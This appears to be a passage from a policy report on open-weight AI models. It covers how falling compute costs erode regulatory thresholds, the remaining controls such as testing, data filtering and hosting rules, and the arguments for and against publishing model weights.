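
The compute figures are estimates, and the models in each pair come from different companies, so part of the fall may reflect differences between developers. The later models may also have relied partly on distillation, in which case some of the work was done in someone else's data centre. A threefold fall a year is a cautious working rate, though progress may now be faster.

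Suppose ten organisations can train a model with some ability today, and the compute requirement falls threefold a year. In two years the same ability will need one ninth of the compute, so a training run that takes 90,000 chips now would take 10,000. The number of organisations with that many chips depends on how unevenly chip ownership is distributed. If each halving of the requirement doubles the number that qualify, there will be 90, but if each halving raises it by only about 40 per cent, there will be 30. Falling chip prices would add more, though the current memory shortage is pushing prices up.

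Because developers need less computation each year to train a model with a given ability, a fixed legal threshold on training computation covers fewer of the models that have that ability. GLM-4.7 was trained with less than a twentieth of the AI Diffusion Rule's threshold of 10²⁶ calculations, yet it outscored Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic's flagship ten months earlier.

Pilz and colleagues call this widening of access the access effect. They also describe a performance effect, in which the same efficiency gains let every developer do more with the compute it has. DeepSeek's R1 (May 2025) and V3.2 (December 2025) used almost the same training compute, but the later model scored four points higher on the ECI. Developers with the most compute benefit too, so they tend to reach each new ability first.

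Leading developers are also buying more chips. If a leading developer's training compute grows about 2.5-fold a year, as fast as worldwide sales of AI compute, and efficiency improves threefold a year, each of its training runs in two years will be equivalent to about 56 of today's. A newcomer that has only just reached today's standard will then be far behind. Controls on the few largest developers can therefore keep covering the newest abilities, but they stop covering any particular dangerous ability after some years.

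The leaders' advantage shrinks if performance reaches a ceiling, where more compute adds little of practical use. Its value to defenders also depends on whether a stronger model can undo the damage a weaker one does. Pilz and colleagues think better models might find software flaws before attackers do, but doubt that they could reliably find cures for toxic agents that weaker models helped to design.

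### The controls that remain

Testing before release is a developer's last chance to decide against publishing a model's weights. Z.ai delayed GLM-5.3's weights by two weeks to test and strengthen its safeguards, and gave selected security partners access first, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Open models trail closed ones by months, so two weeks added very little delay, and Z.ai still published the weights. Governments have not made such tests a condition of publication. The White House has a voluntary framework for reviewing some closed models, but it reportedly does not cover open ones, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*.

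Developers can also leave dangerous material out of the training data, so that the model never learns it. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) did this in *Deep Ignorance* for material related to biological threats, using models of 6.9 billion parameters. The models kept their other abilities. Compared with models whose safeguards were added after training, they were more than ten times as resistant to later attempts to teach them the missing knowledge. But they could still use dangerous information that someone supplied with the question, for example through a search tool. A model as large as Kimi K3, which is about 400 times the size of these models, might also work out more of what is missing.

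Filtering is less promising against hacking, because finding a flaw in a program takes much the same knowledge as writing the program. Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 to find flaws by letting it practise. Filtering, like testing, also depends on the developer wanting to do it.

Rules for hosting services could reach many ordinary users. A host can identify its customers, screen requests and refuse service much as a closed developer can, and most businesses would rather rent a model than run one. But a determined attacker can run a private copy. Such rules might work like the limits on cold tablets, which closed many small laboratories but did not stop the large producers.

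The compute needed to run a model is a barrier only for the biggest models. At one byte per parameter, Kimi K3 needs at least 35 Nvidia H100s to hold its weights. GLM-5.3, which is better at hacking, needs about four, plus some working memory. The November rule on renting chips abroad applies above roughly 760 H100s, enough to run well over 100 copies of GLM-5.3. In August 2025, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* listed a finding that models small enough for consumer hardware match the frontier within a year.

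### The case for open release

Open models give customers a cheaper alternative to a few large companies. In Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026), Mozilla's technology chief, Raffi Krikorian, said that cheaper models are good enough for many routine tasks and can cost up to 50 times less. A company with its own copy can keep its data private and adapt the model to its work. It also need not worry that the supplier will retire the model or that a government will order it switched off, as happened to Anthropic's customers in June. The House Committee on Homeland Security severely criticizes Chinese open models, yet its first group of recommendations is about building an American alternative.

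Krikorian also told Axios that he suspects American developers lobby against open weights because they fear the competition (*China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results*, 2026). Anthropic and OpenAI, which have warned about open models with hacking skills, do sell closed models, but Mozilla, Hugging Face and Z.ai have their own interests in openness.

Publishing the weights also lets outsiders check a developer's claims. CAISI could run GLM-5.2 without asking Z.ai's permission or relying on a version that Z.ai might have changed for the test. Some safety research, including work by AISI's staff, is possible only with the weights. If only a few companies hold them, those companies decide who may study the models and which questions researchers may ask.

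The defensive argument is that attackers will eventually get strong tools, so defenders should have them too. Baptista and Chen report that Z.ai says small security teams and volunteer maintainers of open-source software need what Anthropic offered only to selected partners. Hugging Face used open-weight models to fend off an attack, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can then stop millions more.

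### The case against it

Attackers can benefit from open-weight models sooner than defenders. Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3 could turn published Firefox security fixes into working attacks before users had received the update, at a cost of roughly $1,000 for each of six releases. Henry Papadatos, head of the AI risk organisation SaferAI, told The Next Web that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week while a hospital cannot. In September and October 2026 an attacker breached several large South Korean banks, reportedly with a Chinese hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model. The attacker might have succeeded with other tools, but nobody could cut off access to the model once the attacks began.

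Opponents of release can also point to limited access as a less risky way of helping defenders, since a developer cannot revoke anyone's access to weights it has published. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, which found more than 10,000 flaws in critical software before comparable open models appeared. This approach left out the small teams that Z.ai wants to help, but Anthropic could have added them one by one.

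The balance depends on the ability. If an equally capable open model already exists, withholding another mostly deprives honest users. But whoever first publishes a model with a dangerous ability makes that ability available to everyone, whatever other developers decide. A few months' delay is valuable in software because defenders can use it to repair flaws. The same delay may help much less in biology, since no update can protect people from a new pathogen. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biological questions less often than other Chinese models, but much more often than the American models CAISI tested.
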